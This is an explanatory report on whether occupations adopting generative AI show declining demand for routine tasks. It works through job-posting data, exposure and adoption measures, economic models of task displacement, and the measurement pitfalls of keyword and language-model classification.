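# Do occupations that adopt generative AI show falling demand for routine tasks? The evidence and the problems of identifying cause

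## What exactly is being asked?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and similar material in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employers have increasingly named such tools in job advertisements, along with techniques such as prompt engineering, which means wording instructions so that the output is useful. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, searched 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025 and found that mentions of AI skills rose sharply after 2021, while mentions of routine tasks such as "data entry" and "manual coding" declined.

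One explanation is that generative AI tools now do the routine work, so employers no longer look for people to do it. For that to be right, job advertisements would have to be adding AI skills and dropping routine tasks in the same occupations. It would not be enough for advertisements for software engineers to add AI skills while those for office clerks drop routine tasks. The spread of AI would also have to be causing the decline. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things under similar names.

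### An accounts clerk's tasks and skills

A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as a reconciled bank statement. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. O*NET, a US government database, breaks occupations down into tasks. The O*NET OnLine entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, which covers the job title "accounting clerk", lists 28. About 1.6 million people in the United States held such jobs in 2024. They match order forms with invoices, code documents, prepare payroll and copy details from journals into the general ledger. They also answer questions about accounts, look into discrepancies and compile budget data.

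A skill is an ability that a worker brings to tasks. O*NET lists the clerk's skills separately from the tasks, including mathematics, active listening and critical thinking, and adds a long list of software that includes QuickBooks and Excel. Skills and tasks do not correspond one to one. Knowing Excel helps with a dozen of the clerk's tasks, and a single task can require different skills as the tools change. For example, a clerk who used to match invoices by eye may later check the matches that a program suggests.

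Economists use "routine" more narrowly than most people do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Such tasks may be manual, like moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, or cognitive, like the calculations bookkeepers once did by hand. Matching an invoice to an order is routine because the figures either agree or they don't, and the firm can specify in advance what to do in either case.

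In this report, a routine task is one that follows explicit rules, whether or not a machine can do it. This is the economists' sense of the word, and a repetitive task isn't necessarily routine in that sense. In O*NET's data, 68% of the clerks who responded rated repeating the same tasks as extremely important in their job, which is good evidence that their work is repetitive but weaker evidence that it is routine. Autor and colleagues classed deciphering scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine because nobody could state the rules for it, even though a clerk might do it all day. Software that learns from examples can now read handwriting, though still nobody has written out the rules. In 2003, the tasks machines could do were nearly the same as the tasks that followed explicit rules, but this is no longer true.

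The table applies this test to five of the clerk's tasks. The tasks come from O*NET, and the skills are ones an employer might list.

| Task | Skills an employer might list | Routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Match order forms with invoices and record the details | Accounts payable software, attention to detail | Yes |
| Transfer details from journals to the general ledger | Data entry, Excel | Yes |
| Reconcile records of bank transactions | Bank reconciliation, Excel | Mostly: the matching follows rules, but tracing the cause of a mismatch may not |
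| Answer questions about specific accounts | Communication, customer service | Partly: looking up a balance is routine, placating a supplier whose payment is late is not |
| Compile budget data from estimates and past budgets | Mathematics, knowledge of budgeting | Partly: the adding-up is routine, judging an estimate is not |

The skills column includes "data entry" and "bank reconciliation", although both are tasks. Employers mix skills and tasks in job advertisements, and studies differ in which they count.

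### What a job posting records

A job posting is an online advertisement for a vacancy. A firm hiring an accounts clerk might write that the clerk will process supplier invoices, reconcile statements and deal with queries, and must know Excel. The posting records what one employer wanted from a prospective employee when it advertised the job.

Job postings contain no information about clerks who are already employed. If a firm gives its six clerks an AI assistant that codes invoices and drafts replies to suppliers, and none of them leaves, the firm posts no advertisement and the change in their work does not appear in the data. Postings depend on turnover as well as growth. O*NET lists 170,000 projected openings for this occupation, even though its employment is projected to shrink over the decade to 2034, because employers replace people who leave.

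A posting is not a record of a hire either. According to Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, some firms advertise when they have no job to fill, in order to collect résumés, or when they have already chosen the candidate, while others hire without advertising. The article also cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues on a US government survey of employers, which found that workplaces reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40% of all hires the next month. The internet has further weakened the link between postings and hires. *The Internet Has Changed the Way Employers Recruit* (2025), from the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab, points out that when posting costs little, employers may recruit less intensely and hold out for the perfect candidate, so openings rise while hires stay fairly steady.

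Job postings give a fair idea of which broad kinds of work employers are hiring for, with some known exceptions. The economist Marissa Hashizume compared about 11.5 million expired US postings with some 184 million job changes in 2025, in a study summarised in the LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*. For most of 22 broad occupational groups, the share of postings was within two percentage points of the share of job changes. Healthcare practitioners had the largest gap, with 14% of postings and only 5% of job changes. Construction had 2% of postings and 6% of job changes, since builders often find work through subcontractors and union halls. Computing jobs, where employers have an obvious reason to ask for AI skills, made up 7% of postings and 4% of job changes, probably because employers advertise one remote position in many states.

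The text of a posting is a weaker guide to the work itself. Work Shift reports that a typical advertisement has about 1,000 words, of which fewer than 200 arguably concern skills. Human resources departments write these texts to attract applicants and to satisfy legal and company requirements. An employer that drops "data entry" from its clerk advertisement may have automated the task, or may have decided that the phrase puts applicants off or that everyone knows clerks enter data. Such omissions distort comparisons between years only a little if employers' writing habits stay the same, but a good deal if those habits change at about the time AI arrives.

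### Three claims

People who say that AI is reducing demand for routine work may mean any of the following:

- Employers advertise fewer jobs in routine occupations. This is a between-occupation change: hiring moves from one kind of job to another.
- Employers advertise the same occupation with fewer routine tasks in it. This is a within-occupation change.
- Generative AI caused one of those changes, or both.

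Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, use "reallocation" for a shift of hiring between jobs and "redesign" for new task content in jobs that employers continue to post. A calculation shows why the two need separating. Suppose there are 1,000 postings, 400 for accounts clerks and 600 for financial managers, and employers mention a routine task in 80% of the clerk postings and 10% of the manager postings. Then 320 clerk postings and 60 manager postings mention a routine task, which gives a routine mention rate of 38%.

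Now suppose employers halve their clerk postings to 200 and raise manager postings to 800, without changing the wording of either. Then 160 clerk postings and 80 manager postings mention a routine task, and the overall rate falls to 24%. Suppose instead that the mix stays at 400 clerk and 600 manager postings, but employers rewrite the clerk postings so that only 45% mention a routine task. Then 180 clerk postings and 60 manager postings mention one, and the rate again falls to 24%. Because the rate drops by 14 points in both cases, a reader cannot tell from the overall rate alone whether clerk vacancies have halved or the clerk's job has changed.

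If both changes happen together, the rate falls to 17%, a drop of 21 points rather than 28, because there are fewer clerk postings left for the rewriting to affect. Researchers who split a change into its parts have to decide how to count that overlap, and Wang and colleagues report it as a separate interaction term.

Popa and colleagues asked whether AI mentions go with fewer mentions of routine tasks "within the same job titles", which is a question about change within occupations. For their analysis over time, however, they kept only the text and date of each advertisement and counted mentions per 1,000 postings in each year. That count could fall in either version of the example. The change within occupations can be large. In a study of earlier waves of computers, Autor and colleagues attributed almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers to task changes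 within occupations with the same name.

Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A chain of shops might close half its branches and advertise for half as many accounts clerks, using the same advertisement as last year. Demand for a routine occupation has then fallen, but the occupation's tasks have not changed and AI played no part. A manufacturer might install invoice-matching software of a kind that predates ChatGPT and hire as many clerks as before, but ask them to resolve discrepancies instead of entering invoices. In that case the job's tasks have changed, but the number of vacancies has not, and generative AI again played no part.

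AI can also affect demand for routine tasks without a decline in either job postings or mentions of routine tasks. Suppose a firm's clerks use a generative AI tool to code invoices. The firm would have dropped coding from its advertisements, but a new tax rule requires it to record twice as much detail on every invoice, so it keeps the task in. Counts of postings and routine mentions stay the same, yet without the tool the firm would have asked for more routine work. A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the data only cover what happened. This leads to the dispute over junior jobs that Wang and colleagues describe, in which some researchers attribute a decline in entry-level hiring to substitution by AI and others attribute it to the wider economy.

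### Exposure and adoption

To identify the effects of generative AI, researchers need to know where it has spread, which they describe in terms of either exposure or adoption. Exposure is how far AI could do or speed up the tasks of a job, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is actual use by a firm or its workers. On the usual occupation-level measures, an accounts clerk whose employer forbids AI tools has the same exposure as one whose employer has bought them for all staff.

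Exposure is easier to measure than adoption because it requires only a list of tasks. On a scale devised by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) could at least double the speed of the work by itself, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In March 2026, Anthropic compared these scores with records of how people use its Claude models at work. By the theoretical scores, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing occupations and 90% of those in office and administrative ones. Actual use of Claude covered 33% of the computing tasks and 67% of data entry keyers' tasks. Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to check the output among the reasons why use lags behind what is possible. Its records also understate total use because they leave out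 people who use other companies' models. Anthropic calls this measure "observed exposure", though it is closer to adoption.

Exposure scores also tend to stay fixed while jobs change. Most researchers build them from O*NET, which resurveys each occupation on a five-year cycle, as Wang and colleagues point out. If employers change the clerk's tasks between surveys, the clerk's score does not change. Wang and colleagues instead scored the tasks in individual job postings, and found that exposure changed substantially over time and varied within occupations.

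Adoption figures come mainly from surveys. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Larger firms use AI more, so the share of workers employed by firms that use it is higher. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison averaged the six latest rounds of the survey and found that, by October 2026, AI use had reached 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and was between 21% and 24% among those with fewer than 50.

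The survey question covers all kinds of AI, including voice recognition, not just generative AI. In November 2025 the Bureau also widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The share of the largest firms using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, but it is unclear how much of that rise reflects greater use rather than the new wording. A firm also counts as a user even if its accounts department doesn't use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions.

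Firms and workers, rather than occupations, adopt generative AI. Studies based on job postings count an occupation as "adopting" if its advertisements often contain an AI skill mention, meaning a reference to generative AI tools or techniques. This proxy can overstate or understate adoption. One employer may ask for experience with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but hire a clerk who never uses it. Another may process invoices with accounting software that contains a language model, but not mention it in the advertisement.

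Even with perfect records of adoption, a decline in routine tasks could have two main explanations other than AI. The mix of employers may have changed. If banks post fewer jobs and technology firms post more, the average clerk posting will list different tasks even though no employer has rewritten its own. Or the decline may continue a trend that began before ChatGPT, in which case some or all of it would have happened anyway.

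## Should generative AI be expected to replace routine tasks in particular?

The expectation that machines will take over routine tasks before other tasks comes from research on conventional computers. Generative AI works on a different principle, so it may not follow the same pattern.

### Rules that somebody can write down

Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that a conventional program needs instructions for every situation that may come up, so computers could replace workers only in tasks that are routine in the sense defined earlier. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell," since people do many things without being able to explain how.

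The economists used this to predict how cheaper computers would affect different kinds of work. Computers would replace people in record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service, sorting and repetitive assembly. They would make people more productive at nonroutine work such as legal writing, medical diagnosis, selling and managing. The economists expected little effect either way on truck driving and cleaning.

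Their model can be written in one line (with *a* here for the exponent, a number between 0 and 1):

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−a) × L_N^a

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computing power and L_N is nonroutine labour. The formula adds C to L_R, so a unit of computing does the same job as a unit of routine labour, and no employer will pay a worker more for that unit than the computer costs. When computers get cheaper, wages for routine work fall too, and some workers move to nonroutine work. Firms use more routine work in total, but machines do most of it and people do less than before. The extra routine work raises the output of each nonroutine worker, as when a lawyer gets quicker access to past cases.

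### Learning from examples

Developers train a language model instead of writing task rules for it. They adjust its internal settings on a vast amount of text until it predicts well how a text continues, then train it further on examples of useful answers. It can draft a tactful letter to an angry supplier, although nobody could write down the rules for tact. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks, the family to which language models belong, in a footnote, and remarked that these had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. Language models now do legal writing every day, which Autor and colleagues gave as an example of a nonroutine task.

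There is also reason to expect generative AI to matter less for routine tasks. If the rules of a task can be written down, an ordinary program may already do it cheaply and without mistakes, so a language model adds little. Accounting software, for example, has done clerks' sums for decades. The routine tasks that people still do have probably survived for some other reason, such as invoices arriving in many different layouts. Generative AI may help with those tasks, but by handling irregular documents rather than by following rules.

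Wang and colleagues similarly contrast earlier automation, which mostly affected routine manual and rule-based work, with generative AI, which seems most relevant to language-heavy, analytical and creative tasks. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, ran a rough test of this contrast. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify about 19,200 tasks twice, once by whether industrial robots and machines could do them and once by whether a general AI model could. About a third of the tasks qualified in each case. The tasks suited to robots and machines clustered in occupations with heavy manual demands, and those suited to AI in occupations with heavy cognitive demands. Both classifications come from a single model, so they show what is plausible rather than what firms have done.

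### Scoring an advertisement for exposure

Most research on this question uses the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 described earlier. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set out the rubric behind it. A rater takes one task from O*NET and imagines a worker of average expertise who already has the usual software. The rater then decides whether a language model would cut the time for the task by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater gives the task one of these labels:

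- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time, or it makes the work worse. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person also go here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model halves the time by itself, through an interface like ChatGPT. Examples are writing to instructions, translating and summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone is not enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would be, such as a program that searches the firm's own records.

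A further label, E3, marks tasks for which the model would have to handle images, such as reading scanned pages. Eloundou and colleagues count E3 as E2 in their analysis. Their main index for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks with those labels. E2 gets half weight because somebody still has to invest in the software. Two other versions mark the extremes: α counts E1 alone, and ζ counts E1 and E2 in full. The authors call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of their estimates.

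An invented advertisement might read: "Accounts clerk wanted to match supplier invoices to orders, key in details from scanned receipts, file paper records, write to suppliers who dispute a payment, and write a short commentary on the monthly accounts." Here is one reasonable way to label it.

| Task | Label | Score | Routine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders | E2: the model needs the firm's records | 0.5 | Yes |
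| Key in details from scanned receipts | E3, counted as E2: the model has to read images | 0.5 | Yes |
| File paper records | E0: physical work | 0 | Yes |
| Write to suppliers who dispute a payment | E1: writing to instructions | 1 | No |
| Write a commentary on the accounts | E1: writing from a short set of figures | 1 | No |

Two of the five tasks are E1 and two are E2, so β = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The average score is 1 for the nonroutine tasks and 0.33 for the routine tasks.

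Suppose the employer now drops both writing tasks from the advertisement. Its exposure falls from 0.6 to 0.33, but its routine share rises from 60% to 100%. If the employer drops the filing instead, exposure rises to 0.75 and the routine share falls to 50%. A study that tracked exposure would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same advertisement from one that tracked routine tasks.

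Raters also disagree. If one rater thought that replying to a supplier required searching past orders, that task would become E2 and the advertisement would score 0.5. In Eloundou and colleagues' comparison, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of labels on this three-way scale. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested three newer models with the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. Changing the model turned a significant negative estimate of AI's effect across counties into an insignificant positive one.

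### Are the exposed tasks the routine ones?

According to Eloundou and colleagues' human raters, the most exposed occupations include survey researchers (a β of 84%), writers and authors (83%), interpreters and translators (82%) and public relations specialists (81%). In 34 occupations, neither the raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. These include dishwashers, meat packers and people who cut and trim materials by hand, and much of that work is highly repetitive. Frank (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, averaged the scores over broad occupational groups. The averages run from 0.07 for construction and extraction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

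Wang and colleagues scored individual job postings and found the same pattern. Exposure is highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in accommodation and food, retail, and transport and warehousing. Senior jobs score higher on average than junior ones.

Exposure to generative AI tends to be higher in occupations with more routine office work and lower in those with more routine manual work. GPT-4 rated proofreaders and correspondence clerks among the most exposed occupations, with scores above 95%. Eloundou and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how one measure varies with another while holding others constant, using routineness scores that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built in 2011. An occupation one standard deviation higher in routine cognitive work scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher on exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. An occupation one standard deviation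 higher in routine manual work scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower. The link with routine office work is modest, since exposure has a standard deviation of about 0.2. It might be stronger if the regressions didn't also hold constant earlier measures of exposure to software and machine learning, which may pick up some of the same office work.

The scores do closely track whether a job involves thinking and handling information at all. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that Eloundou and colleagues' index and another widely used index largely relabel the cognitive content of jobs. A third index, which Michael Webb built by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of tasks, has almost no correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores (Rai reports r = −0.03). Two researchers could therefore both study "AI-exposed" occupations but look at quite different jobs.

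*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* is the best evidence for the view that AI threatens routine work. The OECD compared what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing, administrative work and other codifiable tasks. This is compatible with the other results for clerks, which also show routine office work to be fairly exposed. The results differ for professionals, where the OECD's method finds a larger gap between what AI can do and what the work requires.

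Actual use of generative AI resembles the Eloundou ranking more than the OECD's. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, found that use was highest in management and professional occupations and in tasks such as data analysis, interpretation and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people or equipment.

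"Data entry" is a sensible phrase to look for in job advertisements because the task is both routine and exposed to generative AI. But a general fall in exposed tasks doesn't necessarily mean a fall in routine ones. Wang and colleagues found that average exposure in US job postings declined during 2023. That could have happened because employers asked for less writing and analysis, which are often not routine.

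### Old ratings for new models

The 2023 ratings understate what 2026 models can do. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Current systems can process long documents and images, search the web and operate office software. Economists still use the old scores, which Cohere (2026), an AI company, notes describe the abilities of GPT-4-generation models. Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude also depends on these scores, because it excludes use on tasks rated E0 in 2023.

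In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models re-rate 18,796 tasks under a rubric that assumes a system able to plan, browse and work in standard office programs with the worker's own login. More workers are classed as exposed than under the 2023 ratings if only direct exposure counts, but fewer are if tasks that need additional software (E2) get the usual half weight. The 2023 index already included half credit for software that had not been built. The new index is also adjusted to match observed use of Claude, and adjusting it this way tends to lower scores. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit unbuilt software deserves.

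In the clerk's advertisement, matching invoices to orders scored 0.5 because the 2023 model could not reach the firm's records, not because the work was hard. If the invoices and orders are in ordinary spreadsheets, a 2026 system could open them, so the task would become E1 and the advertisement would score 0.7. Routine office tasks may gain more from this change than writing, which was already at the top of the scale, but this is still a conjecture. When Mouchel and colleagues gave their models more information about each task and adjusted the scores to actual use, exposure shifted towards legal, financial and analytical work.

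### What happens to demand when AI speeds up a task

Even a perfect exposure score would not show whether employers' demand for a task will rise or fall. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model helps workers or replaces them. The usual framework for this question comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe several opposing effects on demand.

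Suppose a firm's clerks handle 10,000 invoices a year and spend six minutes on each, four coding it and two resolving queries. That takes 1,000 hours. If AI takes over the coding, only 333 hours of work remain. This loss is the *displacement effect*. But the service is now cheaper, so the firm may win more business. If the number of invoices triples, the clerks work 1,000 hours again, all of them on queries. This is the *productivity effect*. The firm may also create a new task, such as checking the AI's codes, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call *reinstatement*. If checking takes a minute per invoice, the number of invoices only has to double for the clerks to work 1,000 hours again.

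In the last two cases, demand for clerks is unchanged even though employers no longer ask them to code invoices. Demand for human coding could even grow. If AI only halves the time coding takes, the minimum for meeting the exposure threshold, and the volume of invoices triples, clerks will spend 1,000 hours a year on coding instead of 667. This is unlikely in an ordinary accounts department, where the number of invoices depends on the firm's sales and hardly at all on the cost of processing them, but more likely at a company that sells bookkeeping to other businesses.

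The net effect on the whole economy is an empirical question. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, in which workers' share of income rises if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones, and falls otherwise. Research summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* suggests that new work also pays better, because few people yet have the expertise for it.

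### Jobs that change instead of disappearing

An occupation can continue to exist after losing one of its tasks. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, call a shift in the tasks within a job "job transformation". In their model, a worker has to do every task in the occupation that a machine does not. When a machine takes over a task, the worker divides the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already took.

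AI can transform a job without making it less routine. A numerical example from Freund and Mann (2026), in a later presentation of the work, can be adapted to an accounts clerk to show this. Suppose the clerk spends 20% of the week on letters to suppliers, 40% on entering invoices, 10% on filing and 30% on phone queries. If AI takes over the letters and the other tasks expand to fill the week, invoice entry rises to 50%, filing to 12.5% and queries to 37.5%. Routine work (entry and filing) rises from 50% to 62.5% of the job. If AI takes over invoice entry instead, the routine share falls to about 17%.

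Individual workers may gain or lose. When AI processes documents, a lawyer who was unusually good at that task loses an advantage, while a colleague who is better with clients can spend more time with them. In Freund and Mann's 2025 projections for office jobs, workers who specialise in processing information leave and earn less, while those who are good at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. In the 2026 version, average pay rises for workers in occupations with some exposure and falls for those in the most exposed ones. Both projections take their AI scenario from the Eloundou scores, so they share the weaknesses of those ratings. A related model by Hampole and colleagues also allows workers to make up for losses by moving effort to less exposed tasks.

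### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add that the effect of automation on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both had many routine tasks that computers took over after 1980. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the theory predicts higher pay and lower employment. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. More people could then do the job, so the theory predicts lower pay and higher employment.

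Employment and pay figures match this pattern. According to the paper's estimates from census data, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million between 1980 and 2018, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14 to $12. In another example, Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets less valuable, which led to more drivers on lower wages.

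Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, comparing the tasks listed for each in 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rarer and more specialised words. Pay rose and employment fell where occupations lost inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where they lost expert ones. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because higher productivity met all the demand for their work, a possibility their model rules out by assumption.

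Most of this evidence predates generative AI, which may remove different tasks from the same jobs. If AI writes an accounts clerk's letters and commentaries but leaves the filing, it removes some of the more expert work. As happened with inventory clerks, pay could then fall and more people could qualify for the job, and employers might advertise more of these jobs even though AI does part of the work.

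## How are AI skills and routine tasks measured in job postings?

Researchers measure demand for routine tasks in millions of job postings by counting words, using a commercial list of skills, or having language models pick out the tasks. With any of these methods, routine work can appear to decline because employers' wording or the data changed, even if the jobs themselves did not.

### Keyword lists

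The simplest method is to search postings for particular words, as Popa and colleagues did for both AI skills and routine tasks. Anyone can repeat such a search, and it treats every year's postings alike, but it finds only the words on the list. A search for "data entry", for example, would miss a posting that asks a clerk to "key in supplier details".

Searches for AI skills also produce many false matches, because employers mention AI for other reasons. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched 198.8 million US postings for terms such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and "prompt engineering". They found at least one term in 603,152 postings, or 0.30%. They then used a small language model to select the postings in which an employer was recruiting someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. This left 131,845 postings, about 22%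 of those with a keyword.

One advertisement that failed this test came from HireQuotient, which sells recruitment software based on generative AI. The firm mentioned the technology when describing itself, but the job was to answer customers' questions by chat, email and phone. In another, BytePlus wanted a security engineer and listed large language models among several technologies to research.

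Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped some postings that do concern AI at work. They were looking for "integrators", who build or run AI systems, and their model put people who only use ChatGPT or Copilot in a separate category. An advertisement for an accounts clerk who knows Copilot would therefore not count, although such postings would help show whether clerks' tasks are changing. The filter can also count unrelated postings, because the researchers told the model to lean towards a positive answer and to treat acronyms such as RAG (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering) as references to language models. Project managers also use RAG for red, amber and green progress ratings, so a posting that uses it in that sense could be counted by mistake.

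Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around AI mentions in several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025, using 591 keywords. In 52% of the postings, the context was mainly building AI or using it directly. About a quarter had no clear context, with phrases like "we are an AI-first company". Another 13.6% referred to AI recruitment tools. Such references made up 95% of AI mentions in food preparation jobs, where some restaurants direct applicants to an AI-driven hiring platform. Counting every mention as a skill requirement would wrongly classify these jobs as needing AI skills.

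The choice of keywords also affects which postings are counted. Nearly 74% of the postings in Indeed's sample used the term "AI", while only 2% named ChatGPT. Searching only for product names therefore misses most mentions, but searching for "AI" picks up many that are unrelated to generative AI.

Keyword searches of job postings also miss most of the AI use in the economy. By the end of 2025, 4.2% of US postings on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. In a survey cited by the Federal Reserve (2026), 45.9% of respondents were using language models at work in June and July 2025, and other surveys of workers give figures of 20% to 40%. Postings cover only new hires, so the figures needn't match, but the gap is very wide.

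Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar gap among firms. Of about 281,000 firms, 10,433 had posted at least one integrator vacancy. The number rose to 38,441 when they also counted firms whose workers described such work on their LinkedIn profiles. Missing adopters usually make AI's effect look smaller than it is, because firms that use AI end up in the comparison group of non-users.

The profiles also indicate how many false matches a keyword list produces. In early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, 2.9% of job descriptions on the profiles of workers at adopting firms already contained a term from the researchers' generative AI list. A few may refer to early language models, but others probably use the words in another sense. By late 2024 the share had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and 0.7 points at other firms, so the list also detects something new.

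### Commercial skill taxonomies

Lightcast, a company that collects job postings, extracts the skills in them and gives each a standard name from its taxonomy of about 17,000 skills. This saves researchers from listing every synonym themselves, but they depend on the company's decisions about which phrases belong to which skill.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used this taxonomy to measure demand for AI skills, counting a posting as an AI job if it listed at least one of the 173 skills in Lightcast's AI and machine learning category. The share of such postings rose from 0.16% in 2010 to 0.84% in 2019 and 1.62% in the first eight months of 2024. The category includes ChatGPT, but also neural networks and the machine learning library PyTorch. The entry "Generative AI" made up only about 5% of the AI skills employers listed after 2022, although some other entries also cover generative tools.

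A broad measure like this can mislead readers about when generative AI spread. Indeed's count of AI mentions peaked in early 2022, then fell along with hiring for machine learning and data jobs. It began to rise again in mid-2023, when employers started asking for generative AI skills. Treating the whole series as a measure of generative AI adoption would suggest that firms were abandoning the technology around the time ChatGPT came out.

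Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, used both keywords and the taxonomy. They searched 8.4 million postings from 596 US public companies for generative AI terms and found 34,584 that matched. They then sorted the Lightcast skills in each posting into ten categories devised by the economists David Deming and Lisa Kahn, including cognitive, social and financial skills. None of the ten is "routine", so a researcher counting routine skills has to decide which taxonomy entries qualify.

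Gulati and colleagues checked their measure against O*NET's surveys of workers. For social skills, the correlation was 0.71 across broad occupational groups and 0.49 across detailed occupations. The measure therefore distinguishes, say, sales jobs from construction jobs better than it distinguishes accounts clerks from payroll clerks. These correlations don't test whether the measure tracks changes over time, which matters more for judging whether routine work is declining.

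Results also depend on what researchers count. In Gulati and colleagues' data, 54% of generative AI postings were for computing and mathematical jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab instead counted job titles that mention AI, and found that 63% of those in the United States were outside technology in early 2026. The two sources also cover different periods and employers, but counting titles gives a title with a handful of postings as much weight as one with thousands.

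### Matching postings to O*NET tasks

Skills indicate tasks only indirectly, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also built a measure of tasks. They matched 355,013 postings from a representative sample of 1,000 firms to the 19,265 tasks in O*NET.

The first step scored each O*NET task with TF-IDF, a standard text-search formula, based on the words and word pairs the task shared with the posting. Words that are rare in other texts got more weight, so "reconcile" counted for more than "work". The researchers had already removed standard passages about benefits and equal opportunities. Where a posting had a separate section on duties, they gave that section a weight of 45%, the full text 40% and the job requirements 15%. They then kept the 50 best-matching tasks.

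In the second step, the language model GPT-4o-mini received the posting together with the 50 candidates and selected the tasks that the job required. For an advertisement that asks a clerk to "process supplier invoices", the first step might bring up dozens of tasks that involve invoices or suppliers, including some from purchasing and warehouse jobs, which the model is meant to discard. The model selected a median of eight tasks per posting.

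In the second step, the researchers limited the model to the 50 candidates, which prevents it from inventing tasks but not from choosing the wrong ones. It rated only 58% of its choices as explicitly described in the posting, and 40% as "strongly implied". Including implied tasks helps when employers leave out duties that they think are obvious. But the model may also attribute data entry to every accounts clerk, including one whose employer has automated it, and this would hide a real decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results hold up when they drop the 1.4% of matches with the lowest confidence. Dropping the implied tasks as well would be a harder test.

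O*NET's fixed list can also make a replaced task look like a lost one. Suppose a firm stops asking clerks to code invoices and instead asks them to check codes that an AI tool suggests. If O*NET has no entry matching the new task, the measure records only the loss of invoice coding.

### Classifying each posting with language models

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking tasks from the postings themselves rather than from a list. First, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, extracts three to ten tasks from each posting. Its instructions are to stay close to the wording of the advertisement and not to infer tasks from the occupation. It also assigns each task to a group of skills that Lightcast found in the same posting. Then GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labels each task's exposure as E0, E1 or E2.

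Wang and colleagues give tasks that belong with a specialised skill, such as bookkeeping software, twice the weight of tasks that belong with a common skill, such as communication. The accounts clerk's advertisement in the previous section had an exposure score of 0.6 when all five tasks counted equally. The score would fall to 0.56 if the model assigned "write to suppliers who dispute a payment" to communication and the other four tasks to specialised skills.

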